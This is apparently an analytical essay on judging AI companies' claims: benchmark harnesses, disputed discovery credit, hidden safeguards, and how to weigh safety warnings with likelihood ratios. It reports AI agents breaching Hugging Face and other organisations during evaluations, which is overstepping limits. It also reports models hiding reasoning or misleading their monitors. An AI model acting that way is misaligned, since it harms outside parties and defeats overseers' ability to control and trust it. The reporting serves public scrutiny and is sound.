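| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than on the standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less.

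OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its preferred set-up. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained why the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Turning on the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, use both settings, so a score without them may understate what these products can do.

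ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare companies on equal terms. It also thinks an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with that harness. Both of Astra's scores are accurate, and a customer could have good reason to prefer one and a scientist the other.

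The comparison OpenAI published is harder to defend. Its results table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but Sol and Opus 5 were tested on the standard harness. OpenAI stated in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". OpenAI knew from its July experiment how much those settings could matter. Astra's lead over Sol is 92 points in the table, but 55 when both models use the standard harness. The other 37 points come from moving only Astra to the Provider Adapter.

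A rival model may do just as well with the right harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5. Nobody appears to have verified that figure, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If either result is correct, a near-perfect score doesn't distinguish Astra from Opus 5. Their standard scores of 62.7% and 30.2% still do, so the improvement was real.

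ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Practitioners quickly noticed the two harnesses, and the software developer Willison reported both scores on launch day. TNW printed 99.9% against 7.8% in its launch coverage and later told readers the comparison was wrong.

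### Edited scores and earlier disputes

Some of the other numbers in the announcement changed after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a test of exploit writing doubled to 11.5%, a result that required a reasoning level OpenAI doesn't sell.

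TNW said the edits mostly favoured Astra, but three of the five it describes did not. Two raised Anthropic's scores on a health test, and the third raised Sol's score, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, because companies are still changing the model, the harness and the grading. He suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

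Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were less forgiving. They use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. This can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. If repeated runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of two points, a company that runs it five times and publishes the best result will add about 2.3 points to its score on average. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many runs there were. Reuel and Hardy also found that Astra's system card omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test.

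OpenAI's own table contradicted its largest claim, the headline calling its model "the world's most intelligent". The model scored 61.2 points on an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, barely more than Sol's 60.9 and less than the 65.7 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. OpenAI deserves credit for printing the result, although few people who read the headline would have got as far as the table.

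Two disputes over test results help explain why practitioners doubt developers' claims. In 2025, critics accused Meta of promoting its Llama 4 model with results from an internal version that differed from the one it released. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results. The other dispute began after OpenAI announced a record score on the FrontierMath test in December 2024. It then became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which created the test, admitted that it should have told the contributing mathematicians sooner. The funding and access don't show that OpenAI trained its model on the answers, but researchers who had taken the score as independent evidence learned that they should have asked who paid for the test.

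### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Others can at least repeat the procedure behind a test score, but a claim that an AI model made a discovery on its own is harder to check because it depends on what people already knew and how much they helped the model.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's biologists gave Claude five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked it to find interesting new ones. About 950 agents, copies of the model that can plan and carry out tasks, searched for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates to 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual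 enzyme.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years and had shared drafts and unpublished analyses with Claude. According to a New York Times article republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reporters reviewed his messages, figures and conversations with Claude, which seemed to show that he had used it extensively in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems.

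Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work" describing the system. That can be true even if Mestre found the system first, since he hadn't published. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have recognised the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his team had found that pattern more than a year earlier. The system was probably unpublished before Anthropic's announcement but already known to some specialists.

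Mestre's more serious worry was that Anthropic had trained Claude on his conversations. The company said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. No evidence has contradicted this, but Mestre couldn't inspect the training data. By October he had softened his position. He told CNN, in a report that Scripps News republished as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he couldn't demonstrate any misuse of his work. He now thought it more plausible that the search had involved more human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggested.

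Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists and that its lead author had worked for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background may have chosen a promising place to look. Anthropic's report didn't include the exact prompts. Publishing them and the agents' logs would let other biologists judge how much of the idea came from the instructions.

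Outside scientists also thought the result was preliminary. Anthropic hadn't determined what the system does, and no journal had reviewed the work, but Amodei wrote on X that it might be "a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement.

Mestre had been an enthusiastic customer who said Claude had completely changed how he did science. After the announcement he began moving his projects to other models. He had no proof that Anthropic had used his work, but the move was sensible from his point of view because he couldn't verify the company's assurance, and if it was false he stood to lose the credit for years of research.

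### Limits that users could not see

Practitioners' best protection is being able to try a model themselves. Anthropic briefly weakened that protection when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Worried about AI speeding up AI research, the company added a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Futurism quotes the system card as saying the interventions would "not be visible to the user".

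Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* reports that researchers learned of the limits only later, but the system card had mentioned them at release. Anthropic disclosed that it would limit some requests but hid from users which of their requests it had limited.

This kind of secrecy makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher gives the model some programming problems and it solves 70%. That might be its real ability, or it might be able to solve 80% while the safeguard quietly passes half the problems to a weaker model that solves 60%. An engineer has the same difficulty at work, since a bad answer might come from the safeguard, the model or an unclear question.

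The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 would secretly become less intelligent when it classified someone's machine-learning work as interesting. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect said it felt as though Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. Anthropic gave national security as a reason for the limits, saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to overtake the United States in developing advanced chips and language models. But the limits would also have hindered its American competitors.

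A day after the release, Anthropic told Wired that it had made "the wrong trade-off", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the limits remained. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal.

The benefit of hiding the safeguard was too small to justify misleading honest users, most of whom could not tell that their results were worse than they should have been. Secrecy has some benefit because a visible refusal helps people learn what triggers a safeguard and how to get round it. The episode also shows practitioners' influence. They understood the problem at once, explained it publicly and could take their business elsewhere, and Anthropic changed course within about a day. In experiments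 on repairing trust, people forgave mistakes of judgement more readily than dishonesty. Anthropic's apology presented the episode as a misjudgement, so it would have done less to reassure anyone who thought the company had deliberately deceived its customers.

### A chain of defensible decisions

The Help Net Security opinion article *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* argues that vendors usually lose trust through "a chain of individually defensible decisions" rather than a single betrayal. It compares this to how attackers combine several minor weaknesses to break into a system.

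The article's example is Anthropic's conduct in early 2026. Before the Super Bowl, Anthropic ran ads attacking OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, presenting itself as the company people could trust. On 20 February it launched a security product, and four days later it dropped its pledge to pause. It then refused to work with the Pentagon without a ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ended the relationship and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

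Customers who compare each new policy only with the one before it may accept a series of changes that they would have rejected together. If a company weakens a commitment by 10% five times in a row, each change looks minor, but the commitment ends up about 41% weaker. Customers can avoid this mistake by comparing the current policy with the one they originally relied on.

Not all the events in the article suggest that Anthropic is weakening its commitments. The company lost business by refusing to drop its conditions for the Pentagon, which counts in favour of its integrity, and the article supports the lawsuit. The article also says that Anthropic "quietly" published its new safety framework, although the company released a long explanation with it. Anyone who counts only the steps that weaken a commitment will see erosion at every company. A company may also make five decisions for five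 unrelated reasons, unlike an attacker, who chooses each step with a single aim.

The article concludes that Anthropic still deserves the security community's trust for now, but its author would hesitate to let a company whose position is so ambiguous become deeply entrenched in source code and security systems. That caution is sensible, because a customer who can switch to another product loses less if the trust proves misplaced.

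### When agents broke into real companies

In July 2026, security practitioners got evidence that no company had planned to give them, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, and METR reported the same day that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

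On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, with the earliest breach in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, the Associated Press reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

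The dates matter because a long delay before a company discovers an incident suggests that it monitors its models poorly, while a long delay between discovery and public notice suggests that it is reluctant to admit problems. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents, and the victim had already gone public by then. Anthropic announced its breaches roughly three months or more after the earliest one. If it learned of them only in July, its monitoring was weak, but if it learned of them much sooner, it kept quiet while telling the public in June that Fable 5 was safe for general use.

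These incidents made some earlier warnings more credible. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Mythos only on simulated networks, but the July attack showed that AI agents could break into a real technology company. The attack is also hard to explain as marketing, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

However, Anthropic's warning in April was mainly about criminals and hostile governments using such models. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is better evidence for an older worry that AI systems will pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the attack "what misalignment looks like" because the agents knew they were targeting an outside company. But the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, so the incident is weaker evidence of what a model would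 do when someone asks it to write a letter.

AI companies' assurances of control became less credible, and the companies themselves revised some of them. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. Sam Altman told a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

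When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it offered a new assurance based on a test it had built. The test, informed by the Hugging Face attack, checked whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a very hard or impossible task. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none.

This is a large improvement, and a company should design tests around its own failures. But a score of zero doesn't mean the risk is zero. If the test had 100 runs, for example, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 36 of 1,200 agents. OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring, so staff might find it harder to notice the remaining cases. Good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra,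 which it shelved later that month.

### What insiders add

Employees can see internal models, failed tests and arguments between colleagues, so they can sometimes supply evidence that outsiders lack. Axios (2026) reported in February that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about AI, and that some had quit in protest.

The most prominent resignation came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill all humans. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe" in this danger. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Coxon denied his post was a "marketing stunt". Sceptics sometimes dismiss such warnings as a way of making AI products seem all-powerful. NDTV reported that Coxon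 left before his equity vested. If so, he gave up a potentially valuable stake about ten weeks before Anthropic's share sale, which suggests that he meant what he said.

In an interview quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, compared the two companies and called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player". He didn't think it was cutting corners on safety, but he feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept more risk. If he is right, Anthropic's warnings are sincere, but its good conduct now is a poor guide to how it will act under more pressure.

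Some leaders say similar things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who don't believe they can slow the race safely on their own, so they want governments, competitors and other institutions to impose restraint.

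In November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees doubted Anthropic and OpenAI could release their newest models safely. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* relays the claim that these unreleased models were difficult, and at times impossible, to control during tests. Some reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

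The sources disagreed about what to do. *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a retelling by the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, reports that some employees thought the problem was solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about keeping new models for internal use only. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some employees feared executives would put profits before safety.

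Two dozen sources are a lot for a news report, and they probably didn't all invent the same worry. But their number doesn't show what proportion of the staff agrees with them, because alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Some were outside the two companies, and readers can't tell who saw a test and who heard about it from a colleague. Several people may also have described the same incident.

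Anonymity protects employees who might otherwise lose their jobs, but it also means they face few consequences for exaggerating, so it helps to separate what the sources observed from what they concluded. If a model gave its monitors a misleading explanation, the company's records should contain evidence of it. Equally well-informed people may disagree about whether that makes the model impossible to release safely.

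According to press accounts, neither company denied the substance of the report. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen security. These replies are easier to believe than a flat denial, but they leave out how many employees share the concern and what the tests found.

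Anthropic also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was heavily using an unreleased model for programming and other work and had no plans to release it to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running in a company's internal tests. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but it also leaves outsiders knowing even less about what the model does.

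After the November report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. Public testimony under oath would address some of the weaknesses of anonymous sources, because witnesses would have to give their names and explain how they knew what they knew, and they could face penalties for lying. Legislators could also ask the companies for test records that would confirm or contradict the testimony.

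## How should a reader weigh a safety statement that cannot be checked?

Sworn testimony and test records could settle some of these disputes, but readers usually have to form an opinion long before either is available. They can still learn something from a company's statement by asking whether the company would have made it even if it were untrue. A warning that a model is dangerous is evidence of danger only if the company would have been less likely to issue it about a safe model, and the larger that difference, the stronger the evidence.

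The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a claim. It is the probability that the company would make the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would make it if the claim is false. A statement with a ratio of 1 is useless as evidence. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the statement should raise a reader's confidence in the claim.

### How much a warning should count

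Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model brings a serious new danger. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the danger is real, there is a 90% chance that the company would issue a warning. If it isn't, there is still a 45% chance, because the company might misread its tests or want the attention. The company then issues a warning.

If there were 1,000 models in this position, the company would warn about 270 of the 300 dangerous ones and 315 of the 700 harmless ones. Of those 585 warnings, 270 would be about a real danger, so a reader who sees a warning should think the chance of danger is about 46%.

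There is a quicker way to get the same answer, using odds:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.45, or 2, so the odds become 6 to 7, which is 6/13 or about 46%. If an independent laboratory then tests the model and gets a result that is eight times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 48 to 7, or about 87%.

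Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but the most important one to find out is how likely the company would be to warn about a harmless model. If that were 10% instead of 45%, the first answer would rise from 46% to 79%. If the company were certain to warn about a real danger, instead of 90% likely, the answer would rise only to 49%.

Readers who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on how strongly a warning supports it. If they think the warning is twice as likely to be issued when the danger is real as when it isn't, someone who began at 10% should move to about 18%, and someone who began at 50% should move to about 67%.

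Silence from a company that warns readily is informative, even though its warnings are weak evidence. In the example, the company stays silent about 30 dangerous models and 385 harmless ones, so silence should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 7%.

### Why a second warning adds little

If the company repeats its warning a month later, the second warning is probably not independent of the first, because the company is likely to have the same test results, the same staff to interpret them and the same reasons to want attention. Having warned once, it might repeat the warning with probability 0.99 if the danger is real and 0.90 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.1, so the reader should raise the estimated chance of danger from 46% to about 49%. Doubling the odds again would raise it to 63%, but that would be correct only if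 the two warnings were independent.

Treating each repetition of a warning as new evidence quickly makes a reader overconfident. A reader who started at even odds and doubled them for each of ten repetitions would end up more than 99% sure, despite learning almost nothing after the first. Counting ten newspaper reports of one blog post as separate evidence has the same effect. A later warning deserves more weight if the company has run new tests that could have come out the other way.

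### How much reassurance should count

Suppose a reader is already 80% confident that the risk from a model is low. Suppose also that the company would call the risk low with probability 0.95 if it is low and 0.7 if it is not, since the company might be mistaken or reluctant to alarm customers. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.36, so the company's statement raises the reader's confidence only to about 84%.

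Even if the company always said "low" when the risk really was low, the reader would reach only 85% confidence. To match the laboratory result's ratio of 8, the company would have to say "low" no more than about 12% of the time when the risk was not low.

If the company declines to call the risk low, the reader's confidence should fall from 80% to 40%. Bad news from a company that nearly always reassures people can therefore change their minds far more than good news can.

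### Six questions to ask

Readers rarely need to do the arithmetic, but they can ask questions that bear on it.

1. Would the company have said it anyway? It helps to look at how often the company says similar things and whether it has ever said the opposite.
2. Does the statement cut against the company's interest? If so, it may be a costly signal, but readers have to work out where the interest lies, because a warning can double as advertising.
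3. Is the statement specific enough to fail? If no later event could contradict it, the company can safely make it whether or not it is true.
4. What figure is missing? The company chose which numbers to publish. If another number would have settled the matter, and publishing it would have been harmless, its absence counts somewhat against the claim.
5. Who else has seen the evidence? A person with the raw data can find errors in it. A person who has read only the company's summary can judge the argument but has to take the facts on trust.
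6. What is the speaker's record on this kind of claim? A company that keeps its promises may still be bad at estimating risks.

People often answer the last question too broadly. After Nathan Calvin, a critic who investigates AI companies, published a list of Anthropic's failings, Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had helped safety and cost the company money. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the exchange. Amodei's list includes supporting regulation and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. Both decisions may reflect well on Anthropic's motives, but they don't help a reader judge whether the company can estimate the risk from misalignment.

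### OpenAI's warning about Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said of its unreleased model Astra, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".

OpenAI's safety framework defines a model as "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Calling a model Critical is a serious claim, although outsiders could argue about what counts as "many" or "well-defended".

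The key words in OpenAI's August statement about Astra are "cannot rule out", which describe the state of OpenAI's evidence. They would be accurate whether OpenAI thought the chance that Astra was Critical was 5% or 95%. The statement would still have been true if later tests had shown that Astra fell far short of Critical.

OpenAI had reasons to say this even if Astra was not especially dangerous. It was preparing to sell the model, and it had reason to look careful because the news that its agents had broken into Hugging Face was less than three weeks old. It also gave the story to a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On the other hand, OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical, so it had no habit of using the Critical label to promote launches. It also said it was pausing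 internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Slowing down was a real sacrifice, though outsiders couldn't tell how large, because OpenAI didn't say how much work it had paused.

The most useful missing figures are Astra's test results and the results that would have made OpenAI confident either way. The company cited internal evaluations and "expert assessments" without giving scores or naming the experts. It promised that government agencies and some AI safety organisations would test the model, but in August readers had only OpenAI's own statements.

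A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 seems fair for this warning. A reader who began at 30% would move to between 46% and 56%.

OpenAI made two further statements within a month, and the second deserves more weight. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) repeated that preliminary evidence suggested Astra might be Critical. A reader who had seen the first statement learned almost nothing new about the model. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had run more evaluations and now believed Astra met the threshold. This claim came from the same company and could be wrong, but it was new evidence because it rested on tests that might have shown that Astra was below the threshold.

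In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, as thezvi reported. If every new flagship model gets the label, readers will learn less from each use of it, even if OpenAI is right every time.

### Anthropic's "low" risk from misalignment

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low".

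The sentence calls the risk "low" without giving a probability or a period. The words "catastrophic" and "misalignment" also narrow the claim. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic described the danger as actions by an AI system that irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model could break into a company's computers, as Claude models had done, without contradicting the rating. The rating also excludes harm from people misusing a model. Anthropic's August risk report covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons separately, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong, notes that even these three categories are not exhaustive.

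Vague words become more of a problem when an argument combines several of them. In the headings of its risk report, Anthropic calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and a 75% chance that safeguards would prevent the harm, which leaves a 0.25% chance of misalignment that the safeguards don't contain. Another might read them as 10% and 55%, which leaves 4.5%, or 18 times as much.

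Anthropic would probably have given a reassuring risk rating whatever the truth, because a company that called the risk high would struggle to justify releasing the model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It still used "very low" for Opus 5 on 24 July, but raised the rating to "low" three weeks later and has kept it there since.

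The change in the rating is more informative than the rating itself. It went against Anthropic's interest, because it came a few months before the company sold shares to the public. It also shows how much the earlier rating depended on what Anthropic happened to know. The rating rose because of the break-ins by Claude models, which Anthropic disclosed six days after calling the risk "very low" for Opus 5. A new and more dangerous model was not the cause, since the August report covered models that existed on 15 July.

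Outsiders had seen some of the evidence. After the Opus 5.5 card came out, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their "relatively lightweight" review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers said they had changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Because they saw no underlying data, they could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but would have had trouble noticing if the report had left out an incident.

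METR's agreement with Anthropic is some evidence of safety because METR sometimes disagrees with the company. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research very low. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company's report did not adequately support that rating. In November, METR reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's August report with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

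Anthropic's record on claims about its models' behaviour is mixed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Staff noticed only while gathering material for METR that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Calvin also criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a statement the company later walked back.

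All this suggests a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1 for the September rating. The rating may well be right. thezvi, who often criticises Anthropic, tentatively agreed when the company gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating in November. But readers who believe the risk is low should base that belief mostly on other evidence, such as outside testers' findings on the models' limits.

### Errors of cynicism

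A company that gains from a warning is more likely to issue one whether or not its model is dangerous, so the motive only pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Critics of AI companies sometimes mistakenly conclude from the motive that the warning is false. Suppose the company in the first example wanted publicity so badly that it would have warned people no matter what. The reader should then ignore the warning and stay at 30%, because the original reasons for thinking the model might be dangerous are as good as before.

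A warning should lower the reader's estimate of the danger only if companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger. That could happen if companies with dangerous models kept quiet for fear of regulators while companies with harmless ones boasted. If companies warned with probability 0.5 when the danger was real and 0.8 when it wasn't, a warning would reduce the estimate from 30% to 21%. A critic who thinks companies behave like this should offer evidence beyond a profit motive.

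Ulterior motives are also too easy to find. Amodei observed that people could suggest one for every decision on his list. One of those decisions was to use strict biological safeguards, which block so many honest requests that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Anthropic may hope to gain a reputation for caution, but the safeguards block dangerous requests whatever its motive.

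Cynical readers also make the mistake of treating an unverified claim as false. If nobody outside a company can check a claim, it will remain unverified whether or not it is true, so the lack of verification is no evidence against it. A lack of verification does count against a claim when the company could easily have allowed a check and chose not to.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, avoids this mistake. Its author argues that Anthropic's reassurance about an earlier model "outruns the evidence" in places, partly because the model may recognise tests and because other AI models did some of the judging. But the author doesn't conclude that the model is unsafe. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar rule for scientific papers. Researchers who can't share the evidence for a claim, even in confidence, could mention it as context but couldn't use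 it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

### Errors of credulity

People who admire a company's openness can make the opposite mistake and treat candour as proof. When a company admits something embarrassing, the admission is probably true, but that doesn't mean the company has admitted everything or that its reassuring statements are right.

Anthropic's August report contains many admissions. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. A company that wanted to hide its failures would have left these out, but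 one that took eleven months to fix such a gap may have others it doesn't know about. As the missed transcripts show, a company that is trying to be open can still give an incomplete account.

Readers can also easily overlook a company's disclosures in a long document. The Next Web considered the filter failure the most serious thing in the report, but most news coverage led with the misalignment rating. A reader who credits a company for disclosing its problems should at least find out what they were.

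In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety when models are becoming more capable. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is either 1% or 10%. A year without one has a probability of 0.99 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, so a disaster-free year favours the lower risk by a ratio of only 1.1. Someone who was 80% confident in the lower figure should move to about 81%.

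### Acting on a warning one only half believes

After the warning in the first example, the reader thought the danger was slightly more likely to be imaginary than real. Acting could still be sensible, because the decision depends on what is at stake as well as how likely the danger is.

Suppose a hospital hears that a new model may help criminals attack systems like its own. If the danger is real, the hospital expects to lose $10 million. It can prevent half of that loss by spending $2 million on better defences, so its expected saving is $5 million multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. At a probability of 30%, the expected saving is $1.5 million, which is less than the defences cost. If the warning raises the probability to 46%, the expected saving rises to $2.3 million and the defences are worth buying, even though the danger is still less likely than not.

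The improvements are worth their cost at any probability above 40% ($2 million divided by $5 million). If the expected loss were $100 million instead of $10 million, the threshold would be 4%. OpenAI followed the same logic when it decided to tighten its controls before it knew whether Astra was Critical.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a speaker can claim as large a loss as they like. If someone claimed that the loss would be $1 trillion, the $2 million would be worth spending at a probability of four in a million. Once the claimed loss is human extinction, almost any demand seems justified, however weak the evidence. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment, an unarmed mugger promises his victim such an enormous reward for handing over the money that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify it.

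Readers can ask for evidence of how large a loss would be as well as how likely it is. They should also count the harm a precaution could do. A ban on open models, for example, might prevent some attacks but would also take useful tools away from researchers. A company can be right about a danger and still propose the wrong remedy, so its proposal should be open to challenge, especially if the company would profit from it.

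Some precautions are easier to justify than others. Fixing software flaws is useful even if the feared model never arrives, and a temporary restriction does limited damage if the warning proves false. A permanent or very expensive measure needs better evidence.

The same reasoning applies when a company says its model is safe. The reader who moved from 80% to 84% still thinks there is a 16% chance that the risk is not low. If the possible harm is severe, a 16% chance is enough to justify asking for independent tests before release.

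## Can outside checks make safety claims believable?

How much an independent test can settle depends mostly on what the company lets the testers see.

An outsider can use public documents to check whether a company published what it promised and to look for gaps in its argument. Anyone who can use the product can show that a jailbreak exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. Internal records and interviews can show whether the company ran the tests it describes and followed its own rules. An evaluator who works inside the company for a long time can also watch staff make decisions and can examine models that customers never see.

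Long-term access matters because some dangers appear well before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the finished model could not have caught this. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, so it has an interest in companies accepting this argument, but the timing of the attack supports the argument.

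### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels that auditors would use to state how deeply they had looked. At the lowest level, auditors would take most of what the company tells them on trust, while at the highest they would try to catch a company that was actively deceiving them. "Compute accounting" in the table means tracking where a company's computing power goes, which could reveal a model it had trained in secret.

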